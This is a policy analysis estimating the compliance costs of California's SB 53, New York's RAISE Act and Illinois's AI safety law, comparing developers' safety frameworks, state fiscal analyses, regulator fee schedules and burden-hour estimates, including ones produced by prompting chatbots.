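Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, on a seven-step scale from 0 to 100 percent. Two colleagues then checked every score for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The totals ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice in the sample for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

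These numbers measure developers against a higher bar than California's law sets, so they don't show that the typical developer had done less than a fifth of what the law requires. The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the researchers call them aspirational. According to the bill analysis in California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the law prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures but requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, manage and reduce catastrophic risks. A framework can therefore define acceptable risk vaguely, score close to zero on that criterion and still be lawful.

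Scores on individual criteria that resemble the statute are more useful for estimating cost. On rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent, and xAI scored 10. On procedures for escalating and handling incidents, Anthropic and xAI scored 50, while Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft scored 10 or less. On external audit and review, Anthropic scored 75 and OpenAI 50, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10. SB 53 would have made companies write something new where their scores were low. But the scores cover only the text of the frameworks. Google and Microsoft have handled security incidents for decades, and describing an existing procedure costs far less than creating one.

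Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They used 37 indicators in six areas and chose for themselves how to weight the evidence. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. The evidence runs to June 3, 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, so the grades cover both voluntary and required work.

| Developer | Overall framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance score, 2025 (same study) | Framework grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
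|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |

The two studies agree on which developers rank highest and lowest but disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, which shows how much the rankings depend on the choice of criteria. Neither study scores system cards as such. Stelling and colleagues left them out partly because the cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which suggests that some would need more work than others to satisfy the law.

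### What changed when frameworks became legal documents

OpenAI still has the Preparedness Framework as its voluntary policy, and on May 28, 2026, it announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It is 20 pages long, at about 30,600 characters, less than half the length of the 2025 Preparedness Framework.

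Part of the new document repeats the Preparedness Framework under different labels. The framework had two danger levels, High and Critical. The new document has three tiers, and its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. Its top tier for cyberattacks also closely follows the old wording. The new document refers readers to an appendix of the framework for details of how the company decides on releases.

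The additions are real but mostly short:

- a section on detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents, which refers to a separate internal plan;
- a risk category for harmful manipulation, which has no tiers yet because OpenAI calls its approach exploratory;
- tiers for loss of control, which the company mostly describes as exploratory too;
- a yearly assessment of the framework, and a public changelog within 30 days of a material update;
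- a division of legal responsibility between OpenAI's American company and its Irish subsidiary.

Manipulation and the Irish subsidiary are there because of Europe. The incident section and the changelog answer to California as well.

The biggest change in the text is the definition of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework defined it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document uses the statutory threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The financial threshold fell more than a hundredfold, but the definitions of dangerous biological and cyber abilities hardly changed. OpenAI would probably have changed those definitions too if it had redesigned its tests around the lower threshold, so the new wording looks like a legal adjustment that required little new testing.

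OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The official Frontier Governance Framework omits this requirement and only prohibits deploying models whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A breach of the stricter commitment is harder to prosecute because SB 53's penalties apply to the official framework.

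In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading and also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Whether or not the dispute influenced the new document, it shows that reusing old text can expose a developer to claims that it broke the law.

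Anthropic had earlier made the same split between a compliance document and a voluntary policy. On December 19, 2025, it became the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, protection of model weights and incident response. Anthropic describes much of this as "an evolution of practices" it had followed for years, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy rather than the framework because they considered it more comprehensive.

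In both cases, the legal document draws heavily on existing material. The law required developers to select what to include, put it through legal review, write some new sections and maintain a second text that mustn't contradict the first. These documents may still have to change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still faces in implementing the law. Requiring more detail would widen the gap between the old documents and the required ones.

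### Does the law formalise existing practice?

In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told the California legislature that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The letter, which the bill analysis reprints, cited Anthropic's own scaling policy and system cards, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches.

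Anthropic was campaigning for the bill and had a reason to present compliance as inexpensive. It also had the highest-scoring framework in the industry, so a law modelled on existing practice would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. The letter's list leaves out Meta, Amazon and xAI. CSIS supports the general claim, finding that the state bills that became law "mirror industrial practice" while more demanding ones failed.

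The main evidence against Anthropic's letter comes from the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that the industry "has not yet coalesced around norms for transparency". They found important gaps in what companies disclose about training data, safety practices, testing before release and effects after release. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their training data or report on a model's wider effects. On safety practices and testing, which the law does cover, the criticism applies to some companies much more than others.

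It holds best for xAI. Besides the missing model card, the company removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before finalizing it in August 2025, and it scored 5 percent on treating risks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions. If Alibaba turns out to be covered, it would have even less in place, since it has not published a framework.

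In the invented example from the first section, the developer would have done 800 of the 1,000 shared hours anyway, and the four laws together added 800 hours. For a developer that would have done only 200 of the shared hours, the laws would add 1,400. But any single law adds the same 150 hours for both developers if the other three are already in force. A developer that had disclosed little voluntarily therefore has more work to do under the whole set of laws, but this doesn't increase the work that New York's law adds once California's applies.

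No other law requires the audit that Illinois does, so voluntary practice directly reduces its cost. Anthropic had already committed to a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. The 2026 version of its policy keeps a yearly check. Much of the Illinois auditor's job is similar, though the statute requires more on internal controls and also requires publication. OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls but not of its adherence to its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had mentioned outside expertise without committing to an audit. Anthropic could therefore comply by expanding an existing contract, while most of its competitors could need an entirely new audit.

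### What would have happened without the laws

All of this relies on past practice, which may not show what developers would be doing now if nobody had legislated. Anthropic warned in its letter that without SB 53, companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. If so, documents from 2025 overstate the baseline for 2027.

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. On February 24, 2026, the company dropped that commitment and turned several of its stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that some of the higher requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old promise already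 had an escape clause in case competitors fell short, and that the company didn't lower any safeguard already in place. The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause. The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a consistent pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a release.

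A promise to pause concerns conduct, however, and these laws mainly govern disclosure. In the revision that removed the pause, Anthropic committed to publishing more: a detailed risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. Williams and Freund think the risk reports contain broadly the information called for in SB 53's quarterly summaries and the EU's model reports. The best-known case of weakening is therefore good evidence that developers can withdraw voluntary commitments under competitive pressure, but not that they were disclosing less.

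In December 2025, the law seemed to add almost no compliance cost on nuclear risk because the voluntary policy and the compliance framework overlapped. Two months later, the revised voluntary policy no longer mentioned radiological and nuclear risks or cyber operations, so only the compliance framework covered them.

The comparison also understates the cost of these laws because companies could see them coming. California's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2024, which Newsom vetoed, and the European duties began in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's update added manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, each covered by at least one of the regimes. If a company did that work because a law was coming, the work is a cost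 of the law, even though it appears in the record as voluntary.

Developers' frameworks also influenced the laws, which makes voluntary disclosure hard to separate from compliance. Anthropic says that the principles behind its policy and others like it helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. When a framework resembles a statute, the company may have written it with the statute in mind, or the legislature may have borrowed from the company. A baseline could use only documents from before the legislative push. At the end of 2023, two of the seven developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had a framework. That baseline is surely too low for 2026, since some of the others would have followed their competitors or kept their Seoul promises without any law. A baseline drawn from the 2025 documents is probably too high. For estimating the cost of the state laws, that error is smaller than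 it looks, because companies did some of the 2025 work to prepare for the EU's rules.

Even a complete record of what companies published would not show how much work went into it. A single line about biological risk in a system card may rest on months of testing. Anthropic, for instance, supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people make biological weapons, and still found the results ambiguous. Testing would account for most of the hours behind that line, while writing the disclosure might take an afternoon. OpenAI's 20 pages could have taken two lawyers a few weeks, or several departments half a year of negotiation over which legal risks the company would accept.

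## What legislative fiscal analyses and regulators' charges show

A fiscal analysis estimates what a bill will cost the government and leaves out what companies will spend to comply. Legislative staff in California put the state's yearly cost under SB 53 in the low millions of dollars. That money pays public employees to receive reports, investigate companies and go to court. The figure excludes the hours a developer spends on its framework, so it can't be used to check an industry estimate of compliance costs, or the reverse. Governments sometimes estimate companies' hours in other documents. The state's spending becomes a direct cost to developers only if a regulator can bill them for it. New York and Illinois have given their regulators that power, while California pays from its general budget.

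### California's estimates for two versions of SB 53

The July 17, 2025, version of the bill gave most of the state's work to the Attorney General, whose office would have collected and reviewed incident reports, published a yearly summary and taken violators to court. California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected this to cost about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, according to the Legislature's August analysis. The money would have covered outside consultants and eight posts, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists. The first-year figure is lower, presumably because the law would have taken effect halfway through the fiscal year. The department told the committee that it would need new funding to cover the cost.

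By September 5, legislators had removed the bill's yearly independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Incident reports would go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. The office would also receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which the July version would have made developers publish. The Attorney General would no longer have the power to redefine which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology would take over the yearly review of the definitions.

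The cost estimates also changed. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the September text, the law could cost the Office of Emergency Services low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing, plus a potentially significant one-time amount for the reporting system. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The Department of Justice's cost became unknown, but would be at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired people to enforce the law.

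Governor Newsom's budget proposal for 2026–27 replaced these ranges with specific amounts, which appear in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services would get two posts and $618,000 a year to set up the channels for incident reports and confidential summaries. The Department of Justice would get eight posts and $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million in later years. On March 5, 2026, the subcommittee's staff recommended that legislators hold both requests open.

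| Agency | Estimate for the July 2025 text | Estimate for the September 2025 text | Governor's proposal for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year; eight posts | Unknown; at least low hundreds of thousands if it hires | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year; eight posts |
| Office of Emergency Services | None | Possibly low millions a year, plus set-up | $618,000 a year; two posts |
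| Department of Technology | None | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year | Not on this agenda |

The two requests total about $2.8 million in the first year, less than $1 million above the Department of Justice's July estimate. The split between the agencies was much harder to predict. In September the Office of Emergency Services looked like the more expensive agency, but it requested less than the range legislative staff had suggested. The Department of Justice requested several times its September minimum.

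Its request is close to the July estimate, even though another agency had since taken over the incident reports. The subcommittee's staff called the request roughly consistent with earlier estimates, but it doesn't really match September's. They also passed on the administration's explanation that late amendments had kept the Office of Emergency Services out of the earlier analysis. The September analysis does include that office, so perhaps the administration meant that the office hadn't yet supplied its own figure. Either way, California had trouble predicting what its own agencies would need, and it knows far more about them than about staffing at private AI companies.

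Both analyses also include $2.5 million to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the same bill proposed. That money is unrelated to regulating developers, and adding it to the $2.8 million would nearly double the apparent cost of the disclosure rules. Two smaller costs have no total. Nobody could estimate what the Labor Commissioner would spend on whistleblower cases, and the cost to the courts depends on the number of cases. A courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run, so a ten-day trial at six hours a day would cost the state's courts about $60,000. The developer's own legal bill would probably be much larger.

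### Why the state's costs are a poor guide to developers' costs

The audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53 would have cost developers a lot of money but the state almost nothing. Under the July text, each large developer would have hired an auditor every year from 2030 onward, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. The audit was probably the most expensive duty in the bill for developers. Reading five or ten summaries a year takes very little staff time, and neither analysis gives a separate amount for it.

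Moving the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services had the opposite effect, because the office needed a new system and new staff, while developers only had to change where they sent their reports. Using the fiscal analyses to track the burden on companies would therefore overstate the effect of this change and miss that of the audit.

The requests give some idea of how much paperwork the state expects. If five to ten large developers each send a summary every three months, the Office of Emergency Services would receive 20 to 40 a year. Two people can handle those and a few incident reports. If the office spent all of its $618,000 on 40 summaries, each would cost the state about $15,000. That figure doesn't show a developer's cost per summary, which depends on how much work went into the underlying risk assessment and whether the company would have done the assessment anyway.

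More than three-quarters of the requested money would go to the Department of Justice. The agenda doesn't divide that money between tasks, but under the final law the department's main job is enforcement. California seems to expect investigations and lawsuits to take more staff time than reading reports. Companies that are investigated or sued would have to answer investigators' questions and pay their own lawyers, and neither fiscal analysis estimates that cost.

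### What is known about New York and Illinois

When New York agencies propose a rule, they normally have to publish a regulatory impact statement that estimates the cost to the businesses it covers. No such statement for the RAISE Act appears to be public. One may follow, because the act authorizes the state's new AI office to write rules and add reporting requirements. But that statement might estimate only the cost a rule adds, not the cost of the act itself.

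The new office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Asrow (2026) told legislators that it would be a stand-alone office supported by the Department of Financial Services and would cover digital safety and technology governance in general. Asrow, the department's acting head, gave no budget or headcount in that description. In September, Governor Hochul named DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. EconoTimes reported that the registration portal opened on November 10 but did not give the amount of the charge that large developers must pay.

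DIGIT has no published budget, so its duties are the best guide to its size. Under the amending bill on the New York State Senate's website, DIGIT must run a channel for incident reports and a confidential one for risk summaries, review developers' incident reports, and write a yearly report from 2028. California's Office of Emergency Services has much the same duties, for which the governor requested two posts. DIGIT must also register developers, publish a list of them, and agree to any reporting schedule that isn't quarterly, and it can impose penalties after a hearing. This work will probably cost more than $618,000 a year.

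Other state budgets suggest what each employee might cost. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) lists $1.7 million for ten new posts in cannabis enforcement, or $170,000 each. California's requests come to about $275,000 per post at the Department of Justice and $309,000 at the Office of Emergency Services, though those amounts may include consultants or computer systems. At these rates, $2 million a year would pay for roughly six to twelve people. Technical experts in frontier AI could cost more, because the state has to compete with developers to hire them.

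DIGIT may also grow. Asrow, who previously ran the Department of Financial Services' supervision of virtual-currency companies, told legislators that the team's headcount tripled during that time. Hochul has said the state could look into requiring an AI "kill switch", which would create new work. DIGIT can recommend changes to the RAISE Act in its yearly report, so the department could argue that studying such ideas is part of administering the act.

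Illinois also plans to charge large frontier developers "proportional fees" to cover the cost of administering and enforcing its AI safety act, according to Berlinger and Correa (2026) in *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. Their article, written in June before the governor signed the act, gives no amount or formula for the fees.

### How a regulator's budget becomes a bill

New York's Department of Financial Services adds up what it costs to run the scheme and divides the total pro rata among large frontier developers. The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the department recover its operating expenses for administering the act, "including all direct and indirect costs". Indirect costs could include rent, computer systems and a share of managers' salaries. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although the department will also handle any incident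 reports they send.

A large developer must both register and pay its assessment to do business in New York. If it pays late, the office can hold a hearing and impose a penalty equal to the assessment it owes. Under the statute, this penalty is added to any other liability, so a developer could pay twice its share.

The department has used this kind of funding before. New York's fiscal 2023 budget let it bill state-licensed virtual-currency companies for their supervision, as it already could with other licensed financial institutions, according to Banking Dive. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reported that the department's proposal gave no indication of how much a company would pay, because the fees would depend on the department's total spending on oversight. Companies that didn't pay within 30 days could face late fees, suspension or the loss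 of their licence.

Frontier developers similarly can't calculate New York's assessment from the statute and have little control over it, because it depends on how many people the department hires. Unlike the EU's supervisory fee for large online platforms, the assessment has no statutory cap, and there are far fewer companies to share it.

Developers won't necessarily pay for DIGIT's whole budget, because its remit is wider than the RAISE Act and the department can recover only the cost of administering that act. On a hypothetical budget of $6 million a year, developers would together owe $2 million if the department attributed a third of it to the act, and $3 million if it attributed half. That proportion could depend largely on how the accountants treat shared staff and overheads. It is also unclear whether the department can recover what it spends on the office before the act takes effect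 in January 2027.

Enforcement costs are also uncertain. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's AI unit will enforce state AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy. The unit isn't part of the Department of Financial Services and its work goes beyond the RAISE Act, so the assessment probably excludes its costs. In Illinois, the fees would include enforcement, according to Berlinger and Correa. The difference could be large. California's request is $618,000 for its Office of Emergency Services alone, but more than four times that with the Department of Justice included.

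### What each developer might pay

If New York's recoverable costs were $2 million a year and five large developers shared them equally, each would pay $400,000 a year. The $2 million is hypothetical but plausible for a small office. The table shows how the charge changes with the number of payers and the total they have to cover. Two rows use California's budget requests as stand-ins for that total, although California doesn't charge developers.

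| Yearly cost to divide | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $618,000 (California's request for reporting) | $206,000 | $124,000 | $62,000 | $31,000 |
| $2 million (invented) | $667,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $2.818 million (California's requests for reporting and justice) | $939,000 | $564,000 | $282,000 | $141,000 |
| $10 million (invented) | $3.3 million | $2 million | $1 million | $500,000 |

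If five to ten developers split the cost, an office on California's scale would cost each of them between $62,000 and $564,000 a year, depending mostly on whether the charge covers enforcement. A charge in the millions would require a much larger regulator. At the staff costs above, $10 million would pay for about 30 to 60 people.

Unlike a developer's other compliance costs, such as writing a framework, its assessment depends on how many companies register. If a sixth developer joined the five in the example, each would pay $333,000 instead of $400,000, or $383,000 if the office had to hire another employee for $300,000 to deal with the newcomer. If one of the original five decided that the law didn't cover it and didn't register, the other four would pay $500,000 each. Developers that register therefore have a financial reason to check the public list for missing competitors.

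The table assumes equal shares, but New York's statute doesn't define "pro rata". The department could, for example, divide the cost by revenue, by number of models, or by the staff time each company takes up. The next table divides the same $2 million among five invented developers that together have $500 billion in revenue and 20 frontier models.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Frontier models | Equal shares | By revenue | By number of models |
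|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | 3 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 | $300,000 |
| B | $50 billion | 6 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| C | $40 billion | 6 | $400,000 | $160,000 | $600,000 |
| D | $9 billion | 3 | $400,000 | $36,000 | $300,000 |
| E | $1 billion | 2 | $400,000 | $4,000 | $200,000 |

With equal shares, Developer E pays $400,000, which is 100 times what it would pay if shares were based on revenue. That is 0.04 percent of its revenue, and it would be about 0.08 percent for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The charge is small for a profitable company but matters more to one that is losing money.

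Developer A resembles a technology group that earns only part of its income from AI models. If the regulator's costs were divided by revenue, Developer A would pay most of them, even if its models created no more work for the regulator than other companies' models did. The department would also have to decide whether to count the whole group's revenue, as the law's threshold does, or only revenue from AI or from New York. That choice would change how much each company pays, but not the total.

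Of the three methods, only charging by model raises a developer's charge when it releases another model. Developer B would pay $600,000 for its six models, $467,000 more than it would for one if the other companies' models and the office's budget stayed the same. A seventh model would raise B's charge to $667,000 and slightly lower everyone else's.

### Charges that don't overlap

A developer can reuse its framework in a second state, but paying New York's assessment does not reduce its Illinois fee. No developer would fund a state regulator voluntarily, so the whole charge is an incremental cost, whichever law is counted first. If Illinois also had $2 million to recover from the same five developers in equal shares, each would pay the two states a total of $800,000 a year. A further state with the same funding rule would add its full charge.

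Some of this money pays for duplicated government work. Each state needs someone to read the same quarterly risk summary, and New York and Illinois can each bill the developer for that person's time.

The charges could therefore exceed the cost of the extra paperwork. In the invented example from the first section, each further law added 150 hours, or $30,000 at $200 an hour. Even the $62,000 charge, which assumes ten developers split the cost of an office as small as California's, is about twice that. Real hours could easily change the result, and the comparison leaves out the Illinois audit.

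An estimate of the total cost to society should include either the regulator's spending or the fees that reimburse it, not both, because they are the same money. The cost to developers includes the fees in New York and Illinois but excludes California's $2.8 million.

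## Official and simulated estimates of the hours companies need

California, New York and Illinois don't appear to have published any estimate of how many staff hours developers need to comply with their laws. The closest official figure comes from a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and never finalized. The rule would have applied to companies training models above the same computing threshold as the state laws, and the department estimated that compliance would take those companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. A policy analyst produced other estimates by asking language models to act as compliance officers.

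### How agencies estimate burden hours

Before federal agencies can require a form or report, they have to estimate how much time it will take. *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the standard formula. The agency calculates burden hours by multiplying the number of respondents by the number of responses each one makes in a year and by the average time per response. It then multiplies the burden hours by an hourly wage and adds any spending on things like equipment and storage to get a cost in dollars. If a rule involves several tasks, the agency does this for each task and adds up the results.

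Suppose ten developers each file four reports a year, and each report takes 20 hours of technical work and 10 hours of legal review. The total burden is 10 × 4 × 30, or 1,200 hours a year, which costs $120,000 at $100 an hour.

The time per response is usually the hardest part to know. Of the four agencies GAO studied, only the Internal Revenue Service surveyed the people who fill in its forms. The others often had data on the number of respondents but relied on professional judgment for the time. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, first assumed that a pharmacist needs about 5 seconds to give a patient a medication guide. After a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists have to print the guide first, the agency raised its estimate to 3 minutes.

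Federal guidance tells agencies not to count hours that respondents would spend anyway as part of "customary and usual business practices". For a frontier developer, an estimate that follows this guidance could exclude most of the hours spent on safety testing and count only the time it takes to turn the results into a filing.

According to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the economists who prepared California's assessment of its new privacy rules talked to people in the industry and estimated that a business would need 120 hours for its first year of risk assessments. They priced those hours at $56.40 each, for a total of $6,768 per business. That rate is the simple average of hourly wages for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), so it assumes that each group does a third of the work.

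Those rules cover the personal data that tens of thousands of ordinary businesses hold, so the 120 hours are of little use for estimating the hours frontier AI laws require. The wages are more useful but probably too low for a frontier developer, because the blend includes no engineers and seems to leave out benefits such as paid leave and insurance. Of the 119 estimates that GAO checked for benefits, 84 also left them out. Adding 33 percent for benefits, the rate in one of the Department of Agriculture's estimates, would raise $56.40 to about $75.

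### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its rule on September 11, 2024, to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have notified the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent it questions about four subjects:

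- its training activities and how it secured them;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave;
- anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security.

The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report could have sent a short confirmation instead.

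This resembles the quarterly risk summaries that the states require, and parts of a transparency report. But the rule didn't require a public framework, an audit or a report within 72 hours of an incident, and it required information about computing clusters, which the state laws don't. The 5,000 hours therefore can't be used as an estimate for any of the state laws, although they give some idea of how much work a regular confidential report might take.

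The bureau's estimate is a single sentence that gives a burden of "5,000 hours per year aggregated across all new respondents", with no list of tasks, wage or dollar cost. The bureau planned to collect the information under an existing approval for its industry surveys and decided that the extra hours didn't require a change to that approval's estimates, which may be why it published no breakdown. In January 2024, it had sent a mandatory survey on the same subjects to companies it believed were developing such models. It could have asked them how long their answers took, but the proposal doesn't mention any such question.

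Critics of the estimate usually quote it as 333 hours per company, a figure that doesn't appear in the proposal and that they get by dividing 5,000 hours by 15 companies. The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its thresholds, so 333 is the lowest average the range allows.

| Companies sharing the 5,000 hours | Hours per company per year | Hours per company per quarter |
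|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 625 |

The number of companies could plausibly be well below 15. The bureau wrote that the computing threshold exceeded what "all or virtually all models in use" at the time had needed. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours each, or about half a full-time job.

The table assumes that the total is right and only the number of companies is uncertain. The bureau may instead have chosen a number of hours per company and multiplied it by the number of companies it expected to report. In that case, the hours per company wouldn't change if fewer companies reported, but nobody outside the bureau knows what number it chose. Dividing 5,000 hours by five or ten companies gives a round number, but dividing by 15 gives about 333. This is weak evidence that the bureau didn't start from 333 hours per company,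 since it may have rounded its total.

Averages also hide differences between companies. A company that owned a large cluster but didn't train models would have had much less to report than a developer with several models and a red team.

### The trade groups' objections

Trade groups told the bureau that its estimate was too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2024) argued that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially with quarterly reports. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, wrote that its members' experience suggested the work would take considerably more time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reached the same conclusion after surveying its members. It called 333 hours the maximum that the bureau expected per company, when it is actually the minimum. TechNet also objected, according to Rinehart.

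CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber didn't provide estimates of the hours. That weakens the objection, because any of their members that had answered the January survey could have said how long it took. The groups also had a reason to describe each report as laborious, since they were asking for fewer. The Chamber wanted one a year, and CCIA and SIIA wanted one or two.

The Chamber said a short report might take a long time because its members would have to coordinate the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models, test them, forecast customers' demand for computing, and give legal advice. That explanation is consistent with five teams each spending 15 hours a quarter on the report, or 300 hours a year in total, which is close to the 333 that the Chamber considered too low. It is also consistent with each team spending 50 hours a quarter, or 1,000 hours a year in total.

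SIIA also asked the bureau to align its questions with the EU Code, which was still being drafted, so that companies operating in several jurisdictions wouldn't have to duplicate work. The trade group therefore expected overlap between regimes to cause some of the burden, and governments could reduce that overlap without asking for less information.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, however, agreed that compliance costs would be minimal compared with those of developing large models or running clusters. This doesn't contradict the trade groups. Even if one company did all 5,000 hours of work at $200 an hour, it would spend $1 million, while a training run above the threshold cost tens of millions. If the bureau had underestimated the hours several times over, the cost would still have been small for the companies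 involved.

Rinehart also quotes an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, which Peko Wan gave to the trade publication PYMNTS. Wan runs a business that helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, and Rinehart doesn't explain how Wan arrived at these amounts. They work out to roughly $1,700 to $2,400 an hour if compliance takes 333 hours a year, or $570 to $816 an hour if it takes 1,000, which is at least conceivable for expensive outside lawyers.

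The bureau never found out who was right, because no company ever had to file a report under the proposed rule and there are no actual hours to compare with the estimated 5,000. The government later repealed the executive order behind the rule, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In February 2026, the proposal was still the only document listed in FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*.

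### Errors in official estimates

Official estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. GAO reviewed the 50 largest information requests at each of four agencies, 200 in all. The estimate for one request was as much as $270 million too low, and the estimate for another was more than 12 million hours too high. The Department of Agriculture overestimated the hours and underestimated the cost of a rule on labelling food with its country of origin. The Department of Transportation left a 30-second task out of its estimate for a vehicle inspection, which made the total about 450,000 hours too low. For 76 of the 200 requests, the agency didn't convert its hours into dollars, and the Commerce Department didn't do so for its AI rule either.

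These examples are mostly arithmetic mistakes or inconsistencies between documents. GAO found them by checking the agencies' calculations, without timing anyone filling in the forms. Its review is good evidence that agencies don't check their numbers carefully, but it doesn't show whether they tend to underestimate the time per response, as the trade groups claimed. Nobody could check the Commerce estimate even this way, because it is a single total.

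The agencies that GAO studied received few or no public comments on most of their estimates. The Commerce rule drew several specific complaints about its estimated hours, so the bureau might have corrected them before finishing the rule, as the Food and Drug Administration did with its estimate of 5 seconds.

### Asking language models to act as compliance officers

In March 2025, Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the Commerce rule and estimate the hours needed to comply in the first year and in each later year. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

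For the Commerce rule, only Claude's estimate was much higher than the official 333 hours per company. Grok's was 14 percent higher and ChatGPT's was lower, which contradicts Rinehart's conclusion that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". The 333 hours comes from dividing the official total by 15 companies. Dividing it by five would give 1,000 hours each, and Claude's estimate would then be 14 percent above the official figure and the other two far below it. Rinehart's conclusion fits the California privacy rules better, particularly after the first year. For risk assessments, the state expected 18 to 36 hours a year, while the models' estimates ranged from 40 to 240.

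In June 2025, Rinehart applied a similar method to New York's bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. The models' estimates for a frontier developer ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each year after that. The op-ed described the first-year work as effectively a full-time job. A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, so the first-year estimates range from about half a job to 1.4 jobs.

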